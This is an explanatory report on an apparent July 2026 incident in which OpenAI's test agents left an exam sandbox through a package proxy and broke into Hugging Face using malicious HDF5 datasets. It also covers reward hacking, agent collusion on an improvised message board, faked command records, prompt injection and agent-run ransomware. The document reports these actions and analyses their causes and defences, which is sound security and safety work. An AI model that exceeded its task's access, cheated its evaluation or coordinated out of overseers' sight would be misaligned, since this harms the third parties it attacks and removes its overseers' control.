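# AI agents that attack software supply chains through malicious datasets

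## Datasets, data-processing pipelines and the July 2026 intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to work on a task without a person directing each action. These agents were taking a security exam in which they had to write a working exploit, a program that uses a software flaw to break into a system. They left their test environment through previously unknown flaws in a package proxy, an internal server that fetches and caches software from public sources. They then uploaded datasets to Hugging Face that, when opened, caused the company's servers first to expose secrets and later to run the agents' commands. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and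 downloaded four private code repositories. The investigators agree that the agents were trying to cheat on the exam, but differ on how the break-in was supposed to help.

### From upload to preview

An ornithologist might want to share a table of forty thousand bird sightings on Hugging Face. She only has to open an account, create a repository (a folder that keeps a history of its changes), and upload the table with a short configuration file that lists the data files and specifies how to read them.

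A dataset worker is a server process that opens uploaded datasets to preview, convert or index them. It reads the configuration to find out which files to open and in what format, then loads them and extracts the first rows. Those rows become available at the "first-rows" endpoint, an address on Hugging Face's servers, and the website displays them as a table. A visitor to the page can see the species, date and place of the first sightings without downloading anything.

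The worker has to open files from strangers because the contents of a preview are only in the file itself. Hugging Face cannot check that a file is safe before opening it, because checking also requires a program to read the file. The company could limit previews to publishers it knows, but then the ornithologist, whom it does not know, would get none.

Reading the bird table is passive, but some file formats let a file point to other files on the machine that reads it, and some configuration systems evaluate expressions in the text. The agents exploited both kinds of feature. Hugging Face's workers also had secrets and access tokens in their environment, the settings that a program receives when it starts, so the same process that read a stranger's file held the company's credentials.

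AI platforms share the risk of processing untrusted files with older web services, which have opened strangers' photographs and documents to make thumbnails for decades and have received malformed ones from attackers for about as long. Hugging Face's first statement, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), therefore claims too much when it describes the data-processing pipeline as the place where AI platforms are "uniquely exposed". Eleven days later, the company called the individual weaknesses familiar and wrote that a capable human attacker could have found and exploited the same flaws. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by skybrian, reproduces the passage.

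### Datasets in the software supply chain

A program's software supply chain is everything that goes into it or that it depends on. This includes packages (ready-made code that programmers download instead of writing), container images (programs bundled with everything they need to run), data, source code, and the systems that build and deliver all of these. A supply-chain attack tampers with one of these and thereby harms whoever trusts the supplier.

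Developers train models on datasets and testers build tests from them, so a corrupted dataset can damage what people build with it. In the July intrusion, however, nobody had to train on the malicious datasets or even download them, because the platform's own systems processed them on arrival. This matters well beyond the preview page because the same platform also stores and delivers models and code that many other organisations depend on.

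In its first statement, Hugging Face used "software supply chain" more narrowly, to mean container images and published packages, and reported that it had checked both and found them clean. That finding leaves out parts of the supply chain under the wider definition, including the dataset through which the agents got in. OpenAI also reports that on 13 July the agents changed a private source-code repository and triggered an automated build there, although nothing from that change reached a release.

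### The companies and the tests

OpenAI ran the exam on its own infrastructure with GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells, and an unreleased internal research model. OpenAI says the internal model did most of the intrusion. According to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, about 95% of the agents involved used the internal model.

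JFrog makes Artifactory, which served as the package proxy. OpenAI ran its own copy instead of using JFrog's cloud service. Modal rents out cloud computing power. One of its customers had put an application on the open internet that ran submitted code without requiring a login, and the agents took it over and worked from there. OpenAI quotes Modal as saying that neither its platform nor the isolation between its customers was compromised. The agents also used leaked credentials to store files in a user's account at another service, which OpenAI identifies in its report only as "Organization 1".

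The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. Each task specifies a software vulnerability for which the agent must produce a working exploit. The agent proves success by retrieving a "flag", data it could reach only by breaking in. The application on Modal belonged to a related test, CyberGym. Hugging Face hosted private CyberGym files, and some of the target programs in OpenAI's runs came in CyberGym images. ExploitGym's maintainers had no part in OpenAI's deployment, according to the Hugging Face summary that the security writer Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*.

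### Testing with the safeguards reduced

OpenAI's commercial models come with classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests. If a model fails a test of offensive skill with the classifiers on, the tester cannot tell whether the model lacked the ability or a classifier blocked the request. When OpenAI (2026) acknowledged the incident, it explained that it runs this test without classifiers to estimate the most a model can do. The company uses the results to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. The results also matter to defenders, because an attacker who gets around the safeguards will be working with something close to the model tested without them.

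OpenAI therefore switched the classifiers off and made the models less likely to refuse. The agents also ran without the instructions that steer OpenAI's products and without "auto-review", a system in which a second model checks risky actions before they go ahead. The only remaining safeguards were the sandbox, an isolated environment meant to stop code from reaching other systems, and whatever restraint the models had from training. The sandbox had no direct connection to the internet, but it did have the package proxy, because agents that write software need to install packages.

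There are good reasons to test models without safeguards, but they do not justify removing every safeguard that OpenAI removed. To measure whether a model can write an exploit, testers must remove whatever blocks it from writing one, but they can keep a second check on which systems the agents touch. When OpenAI later ran the auto-review system over records of the incident, it found that the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tried.

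### Chronology

The times below are in UTC and come mostly from the table of events in OpenAI's technical report. Agents had already reached the internet through the proxy in May and June. OpenAI rebuilt the proxy on 6 July after heavy agent activity had put it out of service, and the outline begins with the first time agents reached the internet after the rebuild.

- 8 July: At 00:06 agents reach a public bug-tracking site. Later in the day they turn the proxy into a message board, on which they exchange notes that OpenAI never meant them to exchange.
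- 9 July: Agents run code in the CyberGym application on Modal and gain full control of its container.
- 10 July: An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset, all with permission to upload, and posts them for the others.
- 11 July: At 04:38 a Hugging Face worker opens a malicious dataset and returns its own settings, secrets included. At 16:07 a worker executes an agent's command for the first time.
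- 12 July: Agents have administrator-level access to a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that runs containers under one control system. They download a private CyberGym file of 731 megabytes.
- 13 July: Agents copy private source code. The last action that Hugging Face could recover dates from 14:14.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announces the intrusion and says that it has told law enforcement. It does not know which model was behind it.
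- 19–20 July: A monitoring alert leads OpenAI to stop its ExploitGym runs. The next day it finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacts the company.
- 21 July: OpenAI states publicly that its own models carried out the attack.
- 27 July: Hugging Face publishes a detailed timeline.
- 26 August: OpenAI publishes its technical report, and Wijk and colleagues publish theirs.

OpenAI didn't understand whose agents had carried out the intrusion until a week after it ended. On 17 July, the company had approached Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data. According to a chronology that programmer Simon Willison compiled from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, the truth emerged when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials it had found and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attacker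 had used them.

News coverage before that point included little about where the attack came from. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the attack as apparently one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack, but did not name the agent's developer.

### Who could see what

Most of what is known about the intrusion comes from Hugging Face, which was attacked, OpenAI, whose agents carried out the attack, and three outside researchers to whom OpenAI gave access. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes Hugging Face's statement of 16 July as the victim's view, to which OpenAI then added what Hugging Face could not have known.

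Hugging Face's fullest account is its timeline of 27 July, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). While removing the intruder, Hugging Face staff retrieved some of the agents' logs from the application on Modal and matched them against the platform's own records. Much of the material was encrypted, and an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, helped decipher most of it. The timeline covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

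Hugging Face could not see what happened inside OpenAI. The timeline relies on OpenAI's announcement for the escape from the test environment, and Hugging Face labels its explanation of the motive as an inference. The company also wrote of "the agent", while Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 700 agents in the attack. Hundreds of agents that shared tools and a launchpad may well have looked like one to Hugging Face.

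Some details differ between versions. In the statement of 16 July, one of the two routes in was a feature that runs a script supplied with a dataset. In the summary of the timeline, the first route is instead a data file that made the worker return the contents of local files. Copies of the summary also differ on what the agents took from customers. In skybrian's copy, the agents accessed challenge solutions stored in five datasets, while in the copy that Schneier quotes, they accessed five datasets whose names and files "suggest a connection" to the two tests. The second wording is safer to rely on because it commits the company to less.

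The timeline is also not wholly independent of OpenAI, which contributed to it (Fortune, 2026). Agreement between the two companies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent sources.

OpenAI could see the most, because it had the proxy's records, its own network logs and the agents' chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. It also had the most to lose, and it is the only source for much of what happened inside its network, although it engaged the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings. Its account has turned out to be incomplete in at least one respect. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found signs that OpenAI's agents had compromised two Hugging Face user accounts as early as 13 May and used them to send oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s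 rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, researchers who reviewed the evidence thought this went beyond what the August report described, though they saw no sign that the probing had succeeded. OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the event of 13 May. Its report does mention an agent that used an exposed token that day, but says the agent was looking for a missing file.

The outside researchers were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts of agents' runs, including the reasoning, and some 1.2 million entries on the main message board, most of them fragments of files. The researchers took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth around $400,000. OpenAI could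 redact anything not already public, and the researchers state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

Their report is the best source on what the agents reasoned and wrote to one another, but a poor source on the damage, because the extent of the compromise was outside the agreed scope. The researchers discuss a further weakness at length. The three of them could not read that much text in six days, so they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. Some of the transcripts were also unreliable. In about 7% of them, agents had faked the record of a command, and every case the researchers found was a small trial.

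A smaller body of evidence is independent of both companies' logs. The agents had stored files in public repositories on Hugging Face, and a security vendor's monitoring service had copied two of these repositories, according to the vendor's account in SC Media, *Dead drops in public*. The vendor recovered 510 objects, including tools, command output and stolen files. The uploads cover only eight and a half hours, on the night of 11 July, of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours.

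## Why an AI agent attacks a data pipeline

An AI agent may attack a data pipeline because a person tells it to, because text it reads while working gives it new instructions, or because breaking in looks like a way to finish a task someone gave it for another purpose. The July intrusion happened for the third reason. OpenAI's instructions for the exam allowed the agents to exploit only one specified vulnerability in each target program. Prevention depends on the cause. A company that sells access to a model can cut off a customer who uses it to break into systems, but that does not stop a model that starts breaking in partway through an exam.

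### Orders from a person

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to spy on about thirty organisations. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and judged that the Chinese state sponsored it. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and stepped in at a few decision points. The operators had to deceive Claude, which they did by telling it that it was running defensive tests for a security firm.

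It is less clear how much a person did in the Jadepuffer attack. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes what Sysdig, the cloud security company where Clark works, considers the first documented ransomware operation that a language model ran from start to finish. The agent entered a server through a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building applications on language models, and searched it for passwords and access keys. It then attacked a separate database server, encrypted 1,342 configuration entries, deleted the originals and left a ransom demand. It displayed the encryption key once and never stored or sent it, so paying the ransom would not have recovered the data.

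Clark infers from the traces that a model was at work. The agent's code included comments explaining why particular databases were worth destroying, which people rarely write in throwaway commands. After one failed login, the agent made a correct repair in several steps within 31 seconds. But Clark could not see the agent's instructions, and Sysdig never learned where the agent got the database's administrator password. Expel's *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026) objects that a human operator still directs the model, and CyberScoop likewise reports that the agent did not accomplish every step. These objections are compatible with Clark's evidence, which concerns who wrote the commands and has almost no bearing on who picked the victim.

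The case also suggests why someone would use an agent to attack AI infrastructure in particular. According to Clark, servers like the one running Langflow often hold cloud credentials and keys to paid AI services, and people tend to set them up quickly without network controls. Hugging Face's dataset workers were similarly attractive targets because they had the company's credentials in their environment.

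### Orders hidden in the input

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing instructions in material that the agent will read. Suppose a company uses an agent to check new datasets for duplicates, and one dataset's description tells any agent that reads it to send the machine's access keys to an outside address. If the model treats that sentence as one of its instructions, it will send the keys, using the permissions the company gave it. The malicious datasets at Hugging Face instead exploited ordinary software that contained no language model.

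Attackers' agents have the same weakness. Clark reports that, in sessions weeks apart, the Jadepuffer agent read text planted in its target and took an action that made sense only if it had understood the text. He presents this as evidence that a language model was carrying out the attack, but it also means that a defender could influence the attacker by planting text. Clark does not say what the text was or how often the agent ignored it, so the success rate is unknown.

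The agents in the July intrusion also read text from other agents with the same kind of task. That text changed what they did, and OpenAI counts it among the causes of the intrusion.

### Tasks that no model could solve

OpenAI attributes the intrusion to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that kept working for a very long time, and messages between agents. It also says that training had rewarded similar behaviour and that the agents ran without its products' safeguards.

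Some ExploitGym tasks name a vulnerability that can't be used to get in. The agent that started the main message board had such a task. By its analysis, the target program discarded the faulty code's output, so the vulnerability could never lead to the flag. It is often hard to tell beforehand whether a vulnerability is exploitable, and ExploitGym's makers included such tasks unintentionally. Wijk and colleagues report the makers' own estimate that these tasks account for roughly 30 to 40% of the targets.

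OpenAI found that, across many attempts, no model had correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198.

The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks discussed, or about 0.47% per task. The other 700 made up 7%, or 0.01% per task. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up, though the true ratio could be between about 44 and 51 because the 93% is rounded. If OpenAI counted each task once, however often agents mentioned it, then at most about 15 of the 700 solved tasks came up.

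The ratio is not due to chance, but it doesn't prove that impossible tasks drive agents to misbehave. An agent stops working once it solves its task, so one that fails has many more hours to come across the board. If the extra time explains the ratio, a slow but solvable task would have had the same effect. Agents with identical tasks also sought each other out and formed teams, so one early question could bring a whole group into the discussion. And the ratio measures what agents discussed, not whether they attacked Hugging Face.

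Some of the 198 unsolved tasks may be very hard rather than impossible. The makers' estimate also implies about 270 to 360 impossible tasks, well above 198, so either the estimate is too high or models found correct answers to some of the tasks it counts as impossible by a route other than the specified vulnerability.

The better evidence for a causal link comes from what agents wrote before they acted and from earlier incidents. The founder of the message board concluded that its task was impossible and then posted a request for ideas. Another agent recognised that the attack was outside its task but wrote: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Two earlier incidents occurred during tasks unrelated to hacking. In May, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet from online documents that it could not open, and it tried to make the package proxy fetch them. A few days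 later, an agent that lacked a protein database file left a note on the proxy asking whether another agent could upload it.

Investigators selected these examples afterwards, without counting the agents that met the same obstacle and reported it. A proper test would give one model both possible and impossible tasks, hold the working time equal, and compare how often it used methods that were not permitted. Until someone does that, it is reasonable to treat impossible tasks as a cause that worked partly by keeping agents busy for longer. The factor of 47 should not be read as the size of the effect.

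### Rewards for unintended routes

An agent with an impossible task could also report that it had failed. OpenAI says agents tend to look for a workaround instead because of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and whatever earns a high score becomes more likely. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns the score in a way the designers did not intend.

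OpenAI found several examples in the training of the models involved. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, though it could compare its outputs with the hidden version's. It used a weakness in the set-up to access the original and copied it into its submission. In another task, an agent had to make a post on a practice social media site show a particular time, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent explored its environment, discovered that its browser had administrator rights, used them to change the time directly and, like the first agent, received a reward.

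OpenAI then searched the chains of thought from past training and found precedents for the July behaviour. Cheating rose over the training runs that contributed to the incident. Out-of-bounds probing of the surrounding infrastructure also rose in one run that fed into the internal research model. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level, but its more serious forms, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply. OpenAI had also trained the research model while agents could reach the internet and each other through the package proxy.

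It is still hard to say how much the rewards contributed. A model that improves with training also gets better at finding weaknesses, so the curves would probably rise somewhat even if no cheat had ever been rewarded. Training a second copy of the model without the rewarded cheats could show how much they mattered, but it would be expensive. OpenAI also designed its searches with the incident in mind, so they are good at finding this behaviour but less useful for judging how unusual it is. OpenAI notes that an intelligent agent should often find shortcuts, which makes it difficult to decide during training which ones to penalise.

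### Persistence and messages from other agents

OpenAI had trained the research model to be highly persistent, and its models rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task. OpenAI also let some agents use far more reasoning than its products allow, and some ran for days. Agents that could work longer were more likely to probe the sandbox and end up on the message board.

OpenAI also trains its models to divide work among themselves with an official collaboration tool. It believes this training carried over to situations without the tool, so that agents that found traces of others began to cooperate through whatever they shared. In July, they used the proxy. Agents on the board assigned tasks, warned each other against duplicating work and sometimes gave up their own chance of passing to run an experiment for the others.

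According to Wijk and colleagues, about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack before one of them showed that a malicious dataset could make a Hugging Face worker return its files. Participation then rose to over 90%. This looks like imitation, but the agents might have made the same choice independently, because they were mostly copies of one model with the same problem and learned of the same opportunity at about the same time. Either way, the board spared each agent the work of discovering credentials and techniques for itself.

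It also gave agents something like orders. On 13 July, an agent admitted that it had mistakenly posted under another agent's name and set off an action that nobody had requested. Agents responded by signing important messages cryptographically so that readers could verify the sender. At least 19 published keys, although one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Even a valid signature proves only that a message came from the same agent as earlier ones, and doesn't give that agent any authority to send others into someone else's servers.

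Agents often recognised that they were going beyond their task. One refused to join after identifying the activity as malicious. Another asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, but dropped the idea when a third agent objected that this would be social engineering. Such hesitation rarely had much effect. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a human or reporting the activity to someone outside, but none of them did either.

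OpenAI described the July attack as an outlier, and its scale may have been exceptional, but the habits behind it were not new. Several people at OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that these models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. The researchers add that other companies' agents have reportedly done so too.

### How many agents took part

The investigators counted each run of a model on a task as one agent. Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board.

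The figure of 1,200 is fairly reliable. It comes from a text search of OpenAI's run records for the board's location, which returned 1,074 runs of the research model and 122 of GPT-5.6 Sol. To check the figure, the researchers had AI agents trace 100 randomly chosen messages. They matched 93 to the exact action that wrote them, and believe another six also came from agents in their collection.

The figure of 700 is less certain because it depends on how GPT-5.6 Sol labelled each transcript. The label covered preparatory work, such as searching the internet for exposed Hugging Face credentials, and some agents may have helped only briefly. The count may therefore include agents that never ran commands on Hugging Face's machines. Both numbers exclude agents that never used the main board, the activity in May and June, and anything that happened after 13 July.

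### What the agents were looking for

Hugging Face offered no motive in its first statement but later inferred that the agents wanted the answers to the tests they were taking. In the account that Schneier quotes, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the two tests and their solutions, which supports this inference. OpenAI similarly writes that the agents were trying to find or steal solutions.

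The investigators from METR and Redwood Research came to a different conclusion. In a short summary of their report, Greenblatt writes that the most common reason for joining was to learn how ExploitGym's scorer worked. Many agents were already convinced that their task had no legitimate solution, in which case there was none to steal. They also had what they believed to be the correct flags. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained a flag as well as whether it was right. They hoped to learn about this check by breaking into Hugging Face, but OpenAI had not switched it on.

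The numbers behind this finding come from 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, from about 8 to 9 a.m. on 11 July. GPT-5.6 Sol read their transcripts and recorded every reason the agents gave.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
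| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

That makes an average of 3.7 reasons per agent, and the gap between 97 and 89 is too small to be conclusive. The case for the scorer rests on a further step, in which the model chose one primary motive for each agent: the scorer for about 60%, and solutions or records of other runs for about 30%. The researchers say they had no time to check these labels carefully and that the two motives were often hard to separate. A record of another run might contain a solution, but it might also show how the scorer had treated that solution.

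The sample also leaves out the agents that started the search. On 9 July the founder of the message board noticed a restricted dataset of recorded CyberGym runs on Hugging Face and asked whether anyone had credentials. The agent that first ran commands on a Hugging Face worker hoped to find earlier agents' logs for its exact task, and thought that even failed attempts might contain something new. Many others had no clear plan but expected to find something useful there that they could share with the board.

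On balance, the investigators' account is better supported than Hugging Face's inference, because it draws on what agents wrote as they decided to join, while the list of datasets they opened fits either motive. But the evidence supports "mainly" and nothing stronger, and only for the agents that joined that morning. A model's written reasoning is also an imperfect guide to what caused its behaviour.

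The disagreement matters for test design as well as for any question of legal intent. If agents attack to get the answers, testers should keep the answers out of their reach. If agents are guessing at how they will be scored, it would help to state the scoring rules and give credit for a well-argued report that a task is impossible. Neither measure takes much effort, so a tester who is unsure which explanation is right can adopt both.

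### What the production settings changed

The rest of OpenAI's explanation concerns the safeguards it had removed for the test. After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation to measure how often a model compromises systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. It compared the short, generic instructions used for testing research models with a production set-up, which included a product's harness (the software that gives a model tools and carries out its actions) and its system prompt (the standing instructions that accompany every request). In preliminary experiments, compromises occurred about one-hundredth as often with the production set-up.

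OpenAI reports this result twice. One passage refers to ChatGPT's harness and a drop of more than a hundred times, and the other to the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and a drop to less than 1% of the original rate. The sizes of the drops agree, but it is unclear whether OpenAI ran one experiment or two. OpenAI writes both times that the rate "can drop" this far, which may describe the most favourable case. It doesn't name the model or give the number of runs or the original rate in either passage.

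Readers cannot judge how strong the evidence is without the original rate of compromise. If 20% of runs had led to a compromise under the research settings, a hundredfold reduction would lower the rate to one run in 500. A tester would then need about 1,500 runs with no compromise to be 95% confident that the rate was that low. If the original rate had been 1%, the tester would need about 30,000 runs.

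Making each agent a hundred times less likely to start an attack also does not necessarily make an incident a hundred times less likely. One agent may be enough if agents can share what they find. In July, a single agent found the Hugging Face tokens and devised the first malicious dataset that worked, and hundreds of others built on this. Suppose, for illustration, that one run in 1,000 would start such an attack and that a company launches 20,000 runs. The company should expect 20 runs to start an attack. A hundredfold reduction lowers that to 0.2, which still leaves a chance of about 18% that at least one run does.

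An outside team that wanted to repeat the experiment would first need a suitable model. OpenAI has encrypted the research model and restricted access to it, and even Wijk and colleagues could not query it. GPT-5.6 Sol is commercially available, but the team would need a version without the cyber classifiers, like the one OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues. The team would also need a closed replica of the environment, with an imitation proxy and an imitation outside company, and would need to define "compromise" in advance. It should vary the harness and the system prompt separately, since OpenAI's comparison changed both, and run each combination with and without messages from other agents. It should also record how many of the solvable tasks the model still solves, because a model that gives up early under the production settings would also break into fewer systems. OpenAI's figure alone does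 not show whether the model gave up early or kept working within its limits.

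## How a dataset can run code on the machine that reads it

A dataset can harm the machine that reads it through disclosure or code execution. In disclosure, the program that opens the dataset reveals secret information, such as a password. In code execution, the program runs the attacker's instructions. At Hugging Face, the agents achieved disclosure early on 11 July and code execution about eleven and a half hours later.

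After a disclosure, the owner has to replace every secret that the program could read. After code execution, the owner also has to assume that the attacker did anything the program's account allowed, and will usually rebuild the machine. A disclosure can still do more damage than code execution if the leaked password opens a more important system than the machine it came from.

### Scripts that come with a dataset

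Suppose the ornithologist had kept her bird sightings in two hundred text files, with the date of each trip only in the file name. A general-purpose program would have no instructions for combining them into a table. For years, Hugging Face handled such datasets with a loading script, a short Python program that the publisher uploaded with the data. When somebody loaded the dataset with Hugging Face's datasets library, the library downloaded the script and ran it on their machine.

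Under this arrangement, anyone who wants the data must be willing to run the publisher's script. An attacker can exploit this without finding a programming error. The script runs with the user's permissions, so a malicious one can read the user's files and send them elsewhere.

Hugging Face withdrew loading scripts in stages. Version 2.16 of the library, from December 2023, introduced a setting called "trust_remote_code", which let users state whether a dataset's script may run. Scripts still ran by default, with a warning. The same version began loading many older datasets from copies that Hugging Face had converted to Parquet, a table format that contains no program, so those datasets no longer needed their scripts. From version 2.20, in June 2024, users had to give explicit consent before a script could run. Version 4.0, in July 2025, dropped loading scripts altogether.

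Asking users for consent protects them little because few people inspect a script before they agree to run it. Hive Security describes a fake copy of an OpenAI model release that reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list and collected about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours. Its loading script fetched a program that stole data from Windows machines. The number of victims is unknown, since many people download a model without running it and automated systems download the same model repeatedly.

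Software can also run custom code without the user's consent. Hugging Face kept the consent setting for its model libraries, but researchers found several ways around it in 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* reports on flaws that the firm Zafran Security found in Diffusers, a library for image-generation models. Diffusers requested a model's configuration, checked it for custom code, and then fetched the files in a second request. An attacker who changed the configuration between the two requests could get code past the check.

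Zafran measured the gap at about 0.3 seconds. An attacker can exploit a gap that short because they don't need to hit any particular user. If 200,000 people a day downloaded a model for the first time, about 2.3 downloads would start every second, and one change to the configuration would catch 0.7 of them on average. Hugging Face fixed the flaws in May by moving the check to the step that loads the code.

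Another of its libraries, Transformers, had a milder version of the same problem. According to CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026), the library saved a publisher's Python file on the user's disk before asking for consent, but did not run it without permission. The file does no damage unless it runs, but a second flaw could cause it to run.

A more serious flaw in Transformers let a model's configuration file run code even when the user had refused remote code, according to SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Hugging Face Transformers library allowed arbitrary code execution*. People downloaded the vulnerable versions an estimated 232 million times in six months. The attack worked only if the user had also installed the add-on package "kernels", so far fewer machines must have been exposed. Version 5.3.0 fixed the flaw.

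Removing scripts avoids all of these problems, because there is no longer a check to bypass. This was a reasonable choice for datasets, since most of them fit into a few standard table formats. Removing scripts would be more disruptive for models, because a new kind of model often needs new code before anyone can run it.

### Pickle files

A dataset without a script can still run code if its file format allows it. Programs often save objects to disk (serialization) and rebuild them later (deserialization). Python's built-in format for this is pickle, which is popular because it can store almost any object without the programmer having to design a file format.

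A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object. Most of them are harmless, such as "take this number" or "make a list of the last five items". Others look up a Python function by name and call it, because some objects can only be rebuilt by calling the function that creates them. Pickle does not restrict which function is called. An attacker can therefore write a file that calls a function for starting other programs as soon as Python loads it. Inspecting the finished object does not prevent this, because the function has already run.

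Python's developers warn in their documentation against unpickling data from an untrusted source. The safest fix is to use a format that can only contain data, such as Parquet for tables or safetensors for the numbers that make up a trained model. Where old pickle files remain in use, a restricted loader can accept only a short list of harmless object types. PyTorch, the most widely used library for training models, has done this by default since January 2025. NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical arrays, has blocked pickled objects in its files by default since 2019.

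Restricted loaders can also be vulnerable. PyTorch's developers fixed a flaw that let a file run code even with the restriction on. A data-only format is safer because its loader doesn't need to call functions that a file specifies.

There is no sign that the agents used pickle against Hugging Face, but they did use unsafe deserialization involving Ruby packages against OpenAI's package proxy.

### Files that refer to other files

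The disclosure on 11 July relied on a feature of HDF5, a format scientists use to store large arrays of numbers. An HDF5 file normally contains the numbers and a description of them, including their type and the dimensions of the array. The feature, called external storage, lets the file contain only the description and the location of a second file that holds the numbers. A laboratory can thus describe terabytes of raw instrument readings in HDF5 without copying them.

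An HDF5 file can refer to data stored outside itself. This is safe as long as whoever wrote the file was entitled to read that data, which can't be assumed when a server opens a stranger's file. In *When an HDF5 file points outside itself*, Heber (2026) explains that the agents uploaded valid HDF5 files that referred to data on the server that would process them. Heber is executive director of The HDF Group, which maintains the format.

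One of the locations was a special file that Linux provides for reading a program's environment variables, which contained the workers' secrets. The worker opened the file as if it held scientific readings and copied its contents into the public preview. The agents also obtained the worker's source code this way. In both cases, the worker ran only its ordinary code for reading a table and none of the agents' instructions.

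Hugging Face had a check on where data could come from. Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* reports that an agent had earlier tried to make a worker fetch credentials from an internal cloud address, but the datasets library blocked the request because the address did not belong to Hugging Face. The check applied only to web addresses, so it did not cover files on the worker's own disk. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the same explanation.

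In both retellings, the local path was in the dataset's configuration, but according to Heber and OpenAI it was inside the HDF5 file. The location affects the repair because a configuration is readable text that a service can check before it opens any data, while a path inside an HDF5 file is visible only to a program that can parse the format. A service that checked only the configuration would have missed a path inside the file. Heber and OpenAI are more likely to be right, because external storage is by definition a property of the HDF5 file. The configuration may still have told the worker which HDF5 file to open.

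Hugging Face fixed the problem by changing how its software handles external references. Heber recommends that any service that accepts strangers' HDF5 files reject external storage unless it needs the feature. He also warns about three related features: links to objects in other files, arrays assembled from pieces of several files, and files that require a plug-in, which is extra code that the library loads from the machine's disk to decompress the data.

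Heber also wants inspection tools that list a file's outside references without following them, so that a service could refuse a suspicious file before reading any of its values. He advises services to give the reading program as few file permissions as possible, but this would not have been enough on 11 July. A Linux program can normally read its own environment even when it is barred from other files, so services have to keep secrets out of that environment.

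### Is a documented feature a flaw?

The HDF Group maintains that HDF5 behaved as documented. Heber writes that attackers did not compromise the library, that it did not run their code, and that Hugging Face fixed the problem without updating HDF5. But he adds that "working as designed" does not settle the matter, because many services now open files from strangers and the format allows more than those services expect.

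There is a good case for HDF5's support of external storage. The library cannot determine who wrote a file, and research groups have archives that depend on the feature. It was Hugging Face that chose to open strangers' files in a process that held the company's secrets. But a programmer who opens one file reasonably expects to read only that file. Many programmers use HDF5 through another library and may never have seen the documentation on external storage.

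An HDF5 file can refer to another file on disk, and this feature works the same way on a scientist's own computer as on a server. A scientist who uses it on her own computer gains no new access, because she could have opened the other file herself. On Hugging Face's server, a stranger chose the file's location, the worker opened the file with its own permissions, and the stranger received contents that they could not access before.

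Security engineers call this a confused deputy, after a 1988 article by the programmer Norm Hardy. He described a compiler that was allowed to write to a protected directory and that let users choose where to save their debugging output. Both abilities were intended, and they were dangerous only in combination. When a user chose the file that held the billing records, the compiler overwrote it.

By this test, Hugging Face's worker had a vulnerability even though the library followed its documentation. The library may still be worth changing, because Hugging Face's repair protects only Hugging Face, and a safer default would protect every program that uses the library. XML, a text format for structured data, has a documented feature that lets a document include the contents of other files, and attackers have used it for years to read files from web servers. Security researchers usually treat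 this as a flaw in the application that permits it, but the developers of several XML parsers eventually switched the feature off by default, as Python's did for one of its built-in parsers in 2018.

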